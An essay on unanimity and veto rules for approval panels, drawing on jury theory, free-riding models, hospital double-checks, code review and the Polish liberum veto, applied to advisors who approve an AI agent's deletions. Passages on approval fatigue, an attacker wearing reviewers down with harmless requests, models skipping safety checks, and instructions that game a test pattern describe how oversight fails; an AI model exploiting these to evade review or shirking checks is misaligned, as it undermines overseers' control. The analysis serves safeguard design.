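Suppose three jurors vote at the same moment without discussion, and the defendant goes free unless all three vote guilty. Before the trial, guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each juror's impression of the evidence is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The jurors think that convicting an innocent person is as bad as freeing a guilty one, so they want a conviction whenever guilt is more likely than not. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent could reason like this:

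1. My own impression makes the odds 7 to 3 that the defendant is innocent.
2. My vote changes the result only if the other two vote guilty, since otherwise the defendant goes free anyway.
3. If the other two vote honestly, two guilty votes make the odds 49 to 9 that the defendant is guilty.
4. Putting all three impressions together, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of guilt, so I should vote guilty.

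If every juror always voted guilty for this reason, the votes would carry no information and step 3 would fail. The stable result lies in between, at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no juror could do better by changing only their own vote. In this example, jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote guilty 31% of the time. The figure rises to 65% with six jurors and 82% with twelve, because more guilty votes from others outweigh a private doubt more easily.

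The table compares this with a majority rule, which needs two, four or seven votes to convict:

| Jurors | Innocent convicted, unanimity, honest votes | Innocent convicted, unanimity, strategic votes | Innocent convicted, majority | Guilty freed, unanimity, strategic votes | Guilty freed, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.1% | 21.6% | 49.9% | 21.6% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 18.6% | 7.0% | 48.5% | 25.6% |
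| 12 | 0.00005% | 20.7% | 3.9% | 47.8% | 11.8% |

Under unanimity, adding strategic jurors makes it more likely that an innocent person is convicted. Twelve jurors convict the innocent and acquit the guilty far less often under majority rule than under unanimity.

The result is less dramatic if the same twelve jurors set a higher standard and want to be 90% sure of guilt. Under unanimity, they convict only 0.5% of innocent defendants but free 86% of guilty ones. Under an 8-of-12 rule, they would vote honestly, convicting 0.9% of the innocent and freeing 28% of the guilty.

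Jurors vote strategically here because unanimity is a stricter rule than they want. If eleven of the twelve think the defendant is guilty and one doesn't, the odds of guilt are still about 4,800 to 1, so only jurors who demand better odds than that have reason to veto honestly. On the deletion panel, two approvals and one rejection leave odds of 307 to 1 that the deletion is good. An advisor who shares the company's goals should therefore veto honestly only if a bad deletion does more than 307 times as much harm as a good one does good. Unanimity is also the company's best rule in that case. If the harm is smaller, the advisor has a reason to approve despite private doubts, to compensate for a rule that is too strict.

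The model also treats each juror's impression as independent evidence. Real jurors hear the same witnesses, so eleven guilty votes may all come from believing one witness who lied. A juror with doubts therefore has less reason to defer to the others.

### Deadlock and discussion

In most American criminal trials, a lone vote to acquit leaves the jury *hung*, or unable to agree, rather than freeing the defendant, and the prosecution may try the case again. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added this possibility to the model and separately allowed jurors some communication before the vote. An earlier version of the paper identifies general conditions under which honest voting is then an equilibrium, and shows that in such an equilibrium unanimity avoids wrong verdicts better than any other voting rule.

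A possible retrial gives jurors a reason to hold out in the three-juror case. If all three must agree on either verdict, and a new jury hears the case whenever they don't, honest jurors eventually reach the right verdict 92.7% of the time. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent, while the other two vote guilty, can now choose between a conviction with a 30% chance of being wrong and a new trial with a 7.3% chance of ending wrongly. Holding out is better unless the burden of a retrial is more than about 23% of the harm of a wrong verdict. However, these jurors would deadlock in 63% of trials, because they never discuss the case.

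Jurors who share the same standard of proof can compare impressions and all vote for the verdict that the combined evidence supports. But if their standards differ, they may have reason to lie. Suppose two jurors would convict at a 60% chance of guilt and the third needs 90%. One of the lenient jurors privately thinks the defendant is innocent, and the other two jurors think he is guilty. Together, their views imply a 70% chance of guilt, which is enough for the lenient jurors but not for the strict one. If the lenient juror admits to the doubt, the strict juror will block the conviction. If the lenient juror hides it, the chance of guilt seems to be 92.7% and the strict juror votes to convict.

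Under unanimity, the lenient juror loses nothing by lying, because if one of the others also had doubts, the strict juror would still block the conviction. A strict juror who foresees this will stop trusting what the lenient jurors say. Majority rule removes the lenient juror's reason to lie, since two lenient jurors can convict on their own, but it gives the strict juror a reason to exaggerate doubts.

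Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) that unanimity supports full information sharing only if all members know they have identical preferences. Feddersen had told Susannah Chen, for *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

### What happened in the laboratory

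Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They gave groups of three or six people a jury-like decision in which each person had private information about the right answer. They varied whether "convicting" required a majority or unanimity, and whether members could deliberate before voting.

Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to the theory, groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule.

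Both results can hold because a small change in how individuals vote has a large effect on the group's verdict when conviction requires every vote. In the six-juror example, jurors who think the defendant is innocent should in theory vote guilty 65% of the time, and the group then convicts 18.6% of innocent defendants. If they did so only 40% of the time, the group would convict 3.8%, about half the rate under majority rule. People could therefore vote strategically often enough to support the theory about individuals but too rarely for unanimity to lose its advantage over majority rule.

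A panel's designer should expect some advisors to approve actions they doubt, but has less reason to fear that unanimity will allow more bad actions than a majority would. Unanimity may still allow many more bad actions than calculations that assume honest voting suggest. In the same example, six honest voters would unanimously convict only 0.07% of innocent defendants.

### How often real juries deadlock

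In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges to report on 3,576 criminal jury trials. The juries hung in 5.5% of them. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) gives the rate as 5.6% where verdicts had to be unanimous and 3.1% where they didn't.

The second figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only 64 trials, in Louisiana and Oregon (Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, *The Hung Jury*). The 3.1% rate represents two hung juries, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 11%. A better reason to expect fewer deadlocks under a lower threshold is that only one or two jurors held out in 42% of the hung juries whose final votes Kalven and Zeisel recorded, so accepting a vote of 10 to 2 would have produced verdicts in those cases.

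In the 1990s, juries in big-city state courts hung in 6.2% of trials on average, according to a later and larger study by the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation for American courts. The rate ranged from 0.1% in one county in Washington state to 14.8% in Los Angeles. Federal criminal juries, which also had to be unanimous, hung in only 2.1% to 3% of trials. The same rule can evidently produce very different amounts of deadlock, so a company can't use the rule alone to predict how often a unanimous panel will deadlock.

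Hung-jury rates vary partly because of how a hung jury is defined. In 382 felony trials that the Center studied closely in four courts, the jury hung on every charge in 7.5% and on at least one charge in 12.8%.

Deadlock seems to depend much more on how close the evidence is than on a stubborn individual. Kalven and Zeisel found that juries hung in 10% of close cases and in 2% of simple cases with clear evidence. They also found that a juror who held out to the end had usually started with other jurors on the same side. In the Center's study, only two of the hung juries whose first vote was known had started with a strong majority for either verdict.

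A minority can also win the others over. Of 89 juries with a strong initial majority for conviction, 11 acquitted, whereas only 3 of 71 with a strong initial majority for acquittal convicted. A group that stops as soon as it has enough votes may miss these reversals. Nobody knows how many of the reversals were correct, because there is no independent record of who was guilty.

In a review of earlier research, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report that juries needing only a majority deliberate for less time and often stop once they have enough votes. Their discussions tend to be "verdict-driven", starting with a vote and arranging the evidence around it. Under unanimity, juries more often try to agree on what happened before they vote, and jurors in the minority have more opportunity to speak. This is good evidence that unanimity makes people talk longer, but it doesn't show that it makes them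 more candid, which Feddersen doubted.

Lowering the threshold also favours the prosecution. Justice William Douglas argued this in 1972, when the US Supreme Court allowed Louisiana and Oregon to keep their majority verdicts. Using Kalven and Zeisel's figures, he calculated that of every 100 hung juries, 44 had one to three jurors blocking a conviction and 12 had one to three blocking an acquittal. Louisiana, which accepted nine votes out of twelve, would therefore get 44 extra convictions for every 12 extra acquittals. This ratio is rough because the figures came from the final votes of only 48 hung juries.

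The Court reversed its position in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), in which a jury had convicted a man of murder by ten votes to two. It ruled that the Constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious crime in state courts, as it already did in federal ones. The majority relied mainly on what a jury trial meant when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment, so the ruling doesn't settle which voting rule leads to fewer mistakes.

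### Which lessons apply to other panels

A deletion panel resembles a jury only in some ways. Its members may vote one after another, and a company that requires unanimity has good reason to stop at the first rejection. An advisor who is asked third then knows that the first two approved and that the third vote is decisive, so the pressure to defer is as strong as it can be. Asking everyone at once avoids this. If the advisors need to talk, the company can have them share evidence before anyone announces a vote, as many unanimous juries do.

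The strategic argument also assumes that the advisors want the same result. A Security Council member protecting an ally, or an advisor who mainly fears blame, has no reason to defer to what the others know.

Whether a rejection is final also affects how an advisor should vote. After a hung jury, the prosecution often doesn't retry the case. In a 1975 study of California trials that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues cite, 26% of such cases ended in dismissal, 41% in a plea agreement and only a third in a retrial. A rejected deletion is usually easier to propose again. Suppose an advisor has doubts, the other two approve, and a bad deletion does 200 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the vote is final, approving is worth on average 0.35 of the gain from a good deletion, so the advisor should approve. If a fresh panel of three honest advisors will reconsider the proposal, a veto is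 worth 0.73 of that gain. Allowing one resubmission therefore makes an honest veto the better choice, provided that the new panel doesn't share the old one's mistakes.

With AI advisors, the company can also decide how much to tell them about the rule. It could show a model the same proposals twice, once with a message that the other advisors have approved and once without, and check whether the model rejects fewer when it sees the message. If so, approval rates from tests without the message will understate how many bad actions the panel lets through.

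Unanimity can be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if someone may have captured a panel of judges, the best rule is to acquit when every judge votes to convict and to convict when there is minimal dissent. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had such a rule.

If a tenth of each advisor's errors on bad actions come from a shared flaw, five approvals from a five-advisor deletion panel make the odds about 1,060 to 1 that the deletion is good. Four approvals and one rejection make them about 149,000 to 1. The rejection is reassuring because the shared flaw would have made all five advisors approve. Most good deletions that pass will be approved unanimously, so this doesn't justify blocking every unanimous approval, but it is a reason to check some of them by other means. A rule that treated a rejection as reassuring would also be easy to exploit, because whoever controlled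 the panel could arrange for one advisor to object.

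## Do approvers check less carefully when others are checking too?

The jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model examine the evidence and may then vote against it. An advisor can also rely on the rest of the panel by approving without checking. Economists call this *free-riding*, which means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. Here, the advisor benefits when others stop a bad action, without spending time checking it.

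### How much checking a panel can expect

Suppose the company asks n advisors about each proposed deletion and needs all of them to approve. Checking takes an advisor effort c and catches a bad deletion with probability d, here 90%. An advisor who doesn't check always approves. When the panel stops a bad deletion, every advisor gains equally, whoever caught it. B is that gain averaged over all proposals, good and bad. If one proposal in 100 is bad and an advisor would work ten hours to prevent a bad deletion, B is six minutes of work per proposal.

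An advisor working alone gains Bd from checking, or 5.4 minutes. If a check takes 32 seconds, the ratio c/(Bd), called r below, is 0.1, and checking is clearly worthwhile. With more advisors, the calculation changes:

1. If each advisor checks with probability p, each catches a bad deletion with probability pd.
2. One rejection is enough under unanimity, so an advisor's check matters only if the other n − 1 advisors all miss the problem. That has probability (1 − pd)ⁿ⁻¹.
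3. Checking is therefore worth Bd(1 − pd)ⁿ⁻¹.
4. If this is more than c, everyone should check more often, and if it is less, everyone should check less often. In the symmetric equilibrium the two are equal, so (1 − pd)ⁿ⁻¹ = r, unless everyone already checks every time.
5. The whole panel misses a bad deletion with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ, which equals r^(n/(n−1)).

With r at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

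| Advisors | How often each one checks | Checks per proposal | Bad actions missed | Missed if all always checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 76% | 2.3 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 49% | 2.4 | 5.6% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 7.7% | 0.00000001% |

Adding a third advisor triples the number of bad deletions that get through. As the panel grows, the share missed rises towards r, which in this example makes a large panel no better than one advisor working alone. With slower checks, a large panel does worse than one advisor. If a check takes a little over a minute and a half, r is 0.3. Three advisors then miss 16% of bad deletions and ten miss 26%, while one advisor still misses 10%.

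Making the agent safer can also lead advisors to stop checking. If bad proposals become ten times rarer, B falls to 36 seconds, and a 32-second check that works 90% of the time is no longer worthwhile even for a lone advisor. Before the improvement, one proposal in 100 was bad and a tenth of those got through. Afterwards, about one in 1,000 is bad and all of them get through, so the company loses about as many databases as before.

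The model assumes that advisors care only whether someone stops the bad deletion. People who take pride in careful work, or expect blame for whatever they signed, will check more than it predicts. It also assumes that any advisor could catch any problem. If only the engineer knows the legal duties to keep records, the engineer can't rely on anyone else to catch a violation. But when advisors' errors share a cause, the panel misses more than the table shows, however hard everyone checks.

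Another assumption is that all the advisors behave alike. An arrangement in which two of ten advisors always check and the other eight never do is also stable, although with the effort assumed here, checking is only just worthwhile for the second one. This arrangement misses 1% of bad deletions instead of 7.7%, and takes less work.

Unanimity encourages some of the free-riding, because one rejection makes everyone else's check unnecessary. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it takes two rejections to stop a deletion. If the other two advisors always check, exactly one of them catches a bad deletion 18% of the time, and the third advisor's check then decides the outcome. Since 18% is above the 10% needed to make checking worthwhile, all three keep checking, and together they miss 2.8% of bad deletions, slightly less than under unanimity. That advantage disappears once r falls below about 0.09. The 2-of-3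 rule also has an equilibrium in which nobody checks, because one rejection can't stop a deletion.

### Why more guards might mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards could reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

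Extra guards can cause a common-mode (correlated) error, because any of them might secretly work for the thieves. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1% in a force of 10 and 4.9% in a force of 50. An extra advisor who can only vote adds no comparable risk, because a corrupt approval has no effect unless everyone else approves too. But if the company gives each new advisor a working credential for the storage system so that they can inspect volumes, any of them could delete a volume directly.

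Social shirking is the free-riding just described. Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they trust the safeguards. If engineers let the agent propose deletions more freely because three advisors will look at them, it may make more bad proposals. In the model, going from one advisor to three cuts the share of bad proposals missed from 10% to 3.2%, so a little over three times as many bad proposals would cancel the benefit.

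There is little evidence for Sagan's argument in nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a generic security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation built from a hypothesis can show that the effect is possible, but not that any power plant suffers from it. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) added other ways a bigger force could do harm, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and cited interviews with guards as some evidence of such effects at US plants. Sagan accepted Bunn's point that these arguments are a reason to think carefully about how many guards to hire, but don't show that extra guards bring no substantial benefit.

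### What double-checking does in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient gets it, which is a unanimity rule with n = 2. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded how each dose was checked, and a reviewer who didn't know this then compared the doses with the patients' records to find mistakes.

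The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses almost always did one, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that might influence the other. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a required double-check than without one, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. When double-checking was optional, nurses did it 26% of the time, and the odds of an error were 29% lower on those doses. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

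A primed check resembles the deletion panel reading the agent's own summary. Priming alone may explain why the required checks did so little, even if no one shirked. The comparison is also weak, because only 231 of the required checks were missing or incomplete. Nurses who volunteered for a second check may have been more careful anyway, or had more time, so the check itself may not explain the 29%. The 36 independent checks are far too few to show what independent checking would achieve.

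Other studies leave the question open. Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. No study measured harm to patients. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees that good studies are lacking but defends judicious use of independent checks.

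In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 mistakes in ordering or preparing drugs that a double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the mistake, and in the other 15 their check didn't cover that step.

### The bystander effect in code review

The *bystander effect* is a group's tendency to leave a task undone because each member expects someone else to do it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues tested for it in a randomised experiment at Meta (*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2023), where engineers can send a code change to a whole team for review instead of choosing a person. For half of 12,500 engineers, software assigned each of these team requests by name to one of the three best-qualified reviewers, chosen at random.

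Naming a reviewer cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, and reviewers spent about as long examining each change as before. One engineer worried that the new assignments would slow down other work, but Rigby and colleagues found no delay in changes that already had a named reviewer.

The Meta experiment is strong evidence that people wait for each other, but that evidence is about review speed, not missed defects. A change at Meta needs only one reviewer's acceptance, so if everyone holds back, the change is delayed. Under a unanimity rule, everyone has to answer, and someone who expects the others to check can approve immediately. The experiment can't show how often that happens.

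### People approving what AI agents do

A developer using a coding agent may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day to approve a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to an earlier company figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

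A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, which suggests they can object when they have something to think about. But people also reject safe plans simply because they wanted something else.

In a more informative experiment from the same article, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Nothing dangerous ran when testers approved the request. They worked in an environment set up for the study, with no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also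 had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing human approval with an automatic reviewer.

If those figures held for a real panel, adding people would barely help. Three such reviewers who erred independently would let through 65% of dangerous commands, even if all three had to approve. It would take 16 of them to stop 90%, the share a single check catches in the free-rider model.

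An attacker could also tire reviewers out on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Based on Anthropic's numbers, an attacker who first sent 50 harmless requests would cut the chance of a refusal by about two-thirds.

People who are careful in one task aren't necessarily careful in another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others. The sample came from social media and a paid survey site, so the exact percentages may not apply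 to developers in general.

Some people stop answering approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but may not show what the script will do. Since the collection contains only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

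Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that cutting the number of requests cures fatigue by itself. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second saw only the ten that a model had passed on, which included all seven excessive ones. A third set standing rules beforehand for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

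| Who decides | Requests seen | Excessive actions approved, of those shown |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 40% |
| A model first, then the person | 10 | 46% |
| The person's own rules first, then the person | 10.9 on average | 67% |

The people with rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved more. They may have trusted requests that had already passed through their own rules, which would be a form of free-riding on a safeguard. However, anyone who chose "never" for a category didn't see requests in it, so the people still answering were probably more permissive. Some "excessive" actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 people who decided everything themselves, and 17 of the 29 with an "ask" rule for deletions, agreed to permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had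 asked the assistant to remove.

Past approvals also make poor training data for an automatic approver. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so it doesn't show that the user wants the system to decide the same way in future.

### Whether AI advisors shirk

AI models may learn to avoid effort that brings them no reward. Malenfant (2026) studied a related problem in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. *Moral hazard* is the temptation to skimp on effort that mostly benefits others and that they can't see.

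In Malenfant's game, two agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it must lose points and give up a small reward to do so. The game measures whether a model will accept a loss to protect a partner. It doesn't test several models approving the same action, so it can't confirm or refute the free-rider table above.

One experiment fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the model's share of the team's reward. Under the game's rules, a purely self-interested player should check only if its share exceeds 35% plus the cost of checking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly, never checking when that would leave it slightly worse off and always checking when that would leave it slightly better off. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46% of the cases where checking would leave it worse off, and Claude Fable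 5 in 98%, although both calculated the payoffs perfectly when asked.

Those differences don't show that some models are dependable reviewers. When both agents played freely, Fable 5 checked 56% of the time if checking was free and never at the highest cost, and Sol's rate fell from 99% to 4% as the cost rose. The instructions also stated the cost of checking. A model asked to approve deletions isn't given a cost, and whether it skimps on checking probably depends on what its training rewarded.

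Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. The team's success rose from 22% to 100%, while checking fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited the fact that the option with the highest listed value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of listed value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. A company that trains an AI advisor only on whether its verdicts were right could likewise end up with one that recognises the usual bad deletions without checking.

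### Remedies, and how much evidence each has

Naming a responsible person has the best experimental support, but that evidence, from Meta, covers only speed. In the free-rider model, naming two of ten advisors to check reduces the share missed from 7.7% to 1%, while naming only one raises it to 10%. Advisors who aren't named can keep their vetoes for anything they happen to notice.

Independent and blind review, where each advisor reaches a view before seeing anyone else's, should prevent priming, but hospitals do it so rarely that the field studies don't show how well it works. It also can't stop free-riding by itself, because the advisors in the model already answer without seeing each other's votes and still shirk. With AI advisors, the company can also avoid mentioning that there are other advisors.

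Planted test cases give each advisor a reason to check that doesn't depend on the others. Suppose 2% of proposals are fake bad deletions, and an advisor gets credit for catching one whatever the rest of the panel does. If the credit is worth at least half an hour of the advisor's time, the tests alone justify a 32-second check. None of the studies here measured whether people check more carefully when they expect tests. Tests can show how poorly advisors check, as Anthropic's experiment did. That experiment changed only the text of a request, which keeps such tests safe.

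Badly designed tests can mislead, however. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, the typical participant found or avoided six of eight hazards but did only one of the seven double-check steps. A test that scored only the hazards would have missed the skipped steps. Planted deletions should also vary, or advisors will learn to spot them, much as Muse Spark's instructions came to reflect the pattern in Malenfant's game.

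Giving advisors different things to check removes their reason to rely on each other. It would also have helped with the 15 simulated drug errors that nobody's check covered. In the opioid simulation, nurses and healthcare assistants were better at noticing expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while physicians were better at noticing allergies, so people with different training may divide the work well. But each kind of problem is then checked only once. If only the engineer checks the legal duties and misses 10% of the problems there, the other advisors won't catch them.

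The Singapore Consensus notes that Microsoft proposed sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a human, so that people are asked less often. The decline over long sessions in Anthropic's experiment supports this, but Yan's results don't. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, suggests the opposite. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But the units reported their own errors, and those with many errors may have introduced the targeted checks in response. Units with no double-checks didn't report significantly more errors, which makes it doubtful that the checking policy explains the difference.

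Making each check quicker avoids that choice. If a request showed what a command would do, such as "permanently deletes a volume last written to yesterday, no backup", an advisor might need three seconds to check it instead of 32. If this quicker check still catches 90% of bad deletions, r falls to 0.01, it is worth it for all three advisors to check every time, and the share of bad deletions missed drops from 3.2% to 0.1%.

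## How can one bad advisor be kept from blocking everything?

Under a unanimity rule, one advisor who rejects everything or never answers is enough to stop good deletions. Consensus sampling has the same weakness if every model holds a veto, because one hostile model can leave the company without an answer. The fault bounds rule out a remedy with no drawback. For each additional blocker a k-of-n group can withstand, it can withstand one fewer advisor who wrongly approves, for example by skipping checks. A company can still choose when to give up that protection and what to get in return, and the best choice depends on why the advisor is blocking.

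### Telling absent, mistaken and hostile advisors apart

An advisor can block a good deletion because they are absent and don't answer, because they mistakenly think it is bad, or because they are hostile and want to do harm or extract a concession. A single blocked deletion rarely shows which of these happened, so the company needs a record of many blocked deletions.

Absence is the easiest to recognise, because an advisor who is really offline also misses routine messages that need only a reply. If an advisor answers those within minutes but goes silent whenever a valuable deletion comes up, the silence is probably deliberate.

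A company can use an advisor's rejection rate to judge whether it is blocking proposals in bad faith. An honest advisor in the deletion example rejects 10% of good proposals and 95% of bad ones, so if 90% of proposals are good, it rejects 18.5% overall. The chance that it would reject five in a row is about 1 in 4,600. If the company initially thought there was a 1% chance that an advisor would reject everything, five straight rejections would raise that to about 98%. A saboteur who rejects only 30% of proposals is much harder to detect, because equally strong evidence would take about 220 proposals on average.

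An advisor who rejects everything isn't necessarily hostile, since a broken program does the same. The advisor's reasons are more informative. One who mistakenly believes that a volume holds billing records should withdraw the objection once the engineer shows that the volume is empty. A hostile advisor will usually find another objection, and someone else may gain from the delay. The company needs to know which kind it is dealing with, because a hostile advisor will adapt to whatever remedy the company tries.

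### An override is a lower threshold with a delay

The most direct remedy is a lower threshold, but going from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 lets through 58 times as many bad deletions. Many organisations prefer to keep the veto and let the other members override it, as the US Congress can override a president with two-thirds of each house. If the other n − 1 advisors can override a single veto, the rule works like this:

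1. If all n advisors approve, the action goes ahead at once.
2. If one advisor objects, the action waits while the other n − 1 consider an override.
3. If none of them changes their mind, the override passes and the action goes ahead.
4. If two or more advisors object, too few remain to override them.

An action therefore eventually goes ahead whenever at least n − 1 advisors approve it and stand by their approval, so this is an (n − 1)-of-n rule with a delay. Unanimity stops a bad action even if n − 1 advisors wrongly approve it, but with the override the group withstands only n − 2 wrong approvals. If n − 1 advisors wrongly approve an action that would destroy a database, the remaining advisor can delay the loss but can't prevent it.

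The delay is useful if the approvers made an honest mistake. On the three-advisor panel, two advisors approve and one objects for 0.7125% of bad deletions. Suppose the objector explains the problem and each of the others then sees it half the time. Both miss it a quarter of the time, so the panel allows 0.19% of bad deletions, compared with 0.725% under a plain 2-of-3 rule. If a mistaken objector talks each of the others out of a good deletion 10% of the time, the panel blocks 7.4% of good deletions, compared with 27.1% under unanimity.

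If the two approvers are hostile, no explanation will persuade them, and the company gains only the time to copy the volume or warn its owner.

Some vetoes expire without any vote. If advisors can only delay, every proposal eventually goes ahead, so the protection depends entirely on what someone does during the wait. A delay can also be as bad as a permanent block, for example when a proposal to free disk space is vetoed for two days and the disk will be full in an hour.

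### The liberum veto in the Polish-Lithuanian parliament

The most famous failure of unanimity took place in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. Its deputies were delegates of local assemblies, which gave them instructions and expected a report afterwards. The historian Robert Frost traces the unanimity principle to the deputies' connection to these assemblies in the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?*.

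For a long time, the unanimity principle did limited damage in the Polish Sejm. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, counts 69 sejms between 1572 and 1652, only 11 of which ended without passing a law. Some laws passed over open dissent, and an objection often removed only the disputed item. At the end of the 1611 session, officials struck out the contested laws and the other 140 stood. According to LDK istorija's *Liberum veto*, a lone delegate in this period could make the majority reconsider a decision, roughly like a delaying veto.

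A single objection then came to void all the laws of a session, because they counted as a single whole, and a deputy could also use an objection to end the session. In 1652 a deputy refused to let a Sejm run past its time limit. In 1669 a veto broke up a Sejm before it had finished, and in 1688 another Sejm ended before business had begun. Of about 150 sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no legislation, and the veto disrupted 32 of those. Together with Czapliński's count, that means roughly half of the sejms after 1652 failed.

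A veto blocks much more when it applies to a whole package instead of a single item. If each of 140 laws independently had a 1% chance of meeting an objection, removing only the contested laws would lose one or two on average. If any objection voided them all, the session would lose every law about three times in four. An agent that puts 140 deletions into one request likewise lets any advisor block all of them, so the company should take separate votes on deletions that don't depend on each other.

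The rule also made obstruction cheap, because an opponent had to bribe only one deputy to wreck a Sejm. Russia and Prussia both did this. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, describes Russia as the veto's careful guardian, because a Sejm that achieved nothing couldn't reform the country.

The veto had a real purpose, however. Czapliński points out that the king could almost always buy a majority with money, estates and offices, so majority voting would have let him impose his will on the nobility. *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* argues that the veto also secured religious freedom and domestic peace while much of Europe fought over religion. The veto's effect is hard to separate from other causes of the peace, but the bribery argument follows from arithmetic, since buying every vote costs more than buying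 a majority. The same rule meant that bribing one member was enough to stop a good law, which became a disaster once rich neighbours wanted to stop good laws.

Poland's liberum veto was hard to reform because a deputy could also veto its abolition. Politicians got round it with *confederated* sejms, which decided by majority. One of these abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791, two years before Russia and Prussia carried out the Second Partition of Poland. A panel that requires unanimity should therefore agree in advance on a way to change its own rules without unanimity. Anyone who can use that procedure can also remove the protection unanimity gives, so it needs a large majority and a long delay.

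### Reasons, budgets and independent reviewers

If objectors must give a reason that someone else can check, an honest advisor can easily comply when the objection rests on a fact, such as a recent write to the volume. The requirement works less well for an experienced engineer who senses that something is wrong but can't yet say what. A language model can also produce a plausible reason for rejecting anything. A dishonest proposer can learn from detailed reasons what to hide next time, so a reviewer should see them before the agent does.

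Limiting the number of vetoes each advisor has caps the damage a hostile one can do. With ten vetoes per hundred proposals, it can block at most ten good deletions. But the honest advisor in the example would reject 18 or 19 of those hundred, so it would run out about halfway through, leaving the panel with one fewer sound advisor. An attacker who controls the proposals can speed this up by sending obviously bad deletions first and the important one last. Counting only vetoes that a reviewer later finds baseless toward the limit can reduce that risk.

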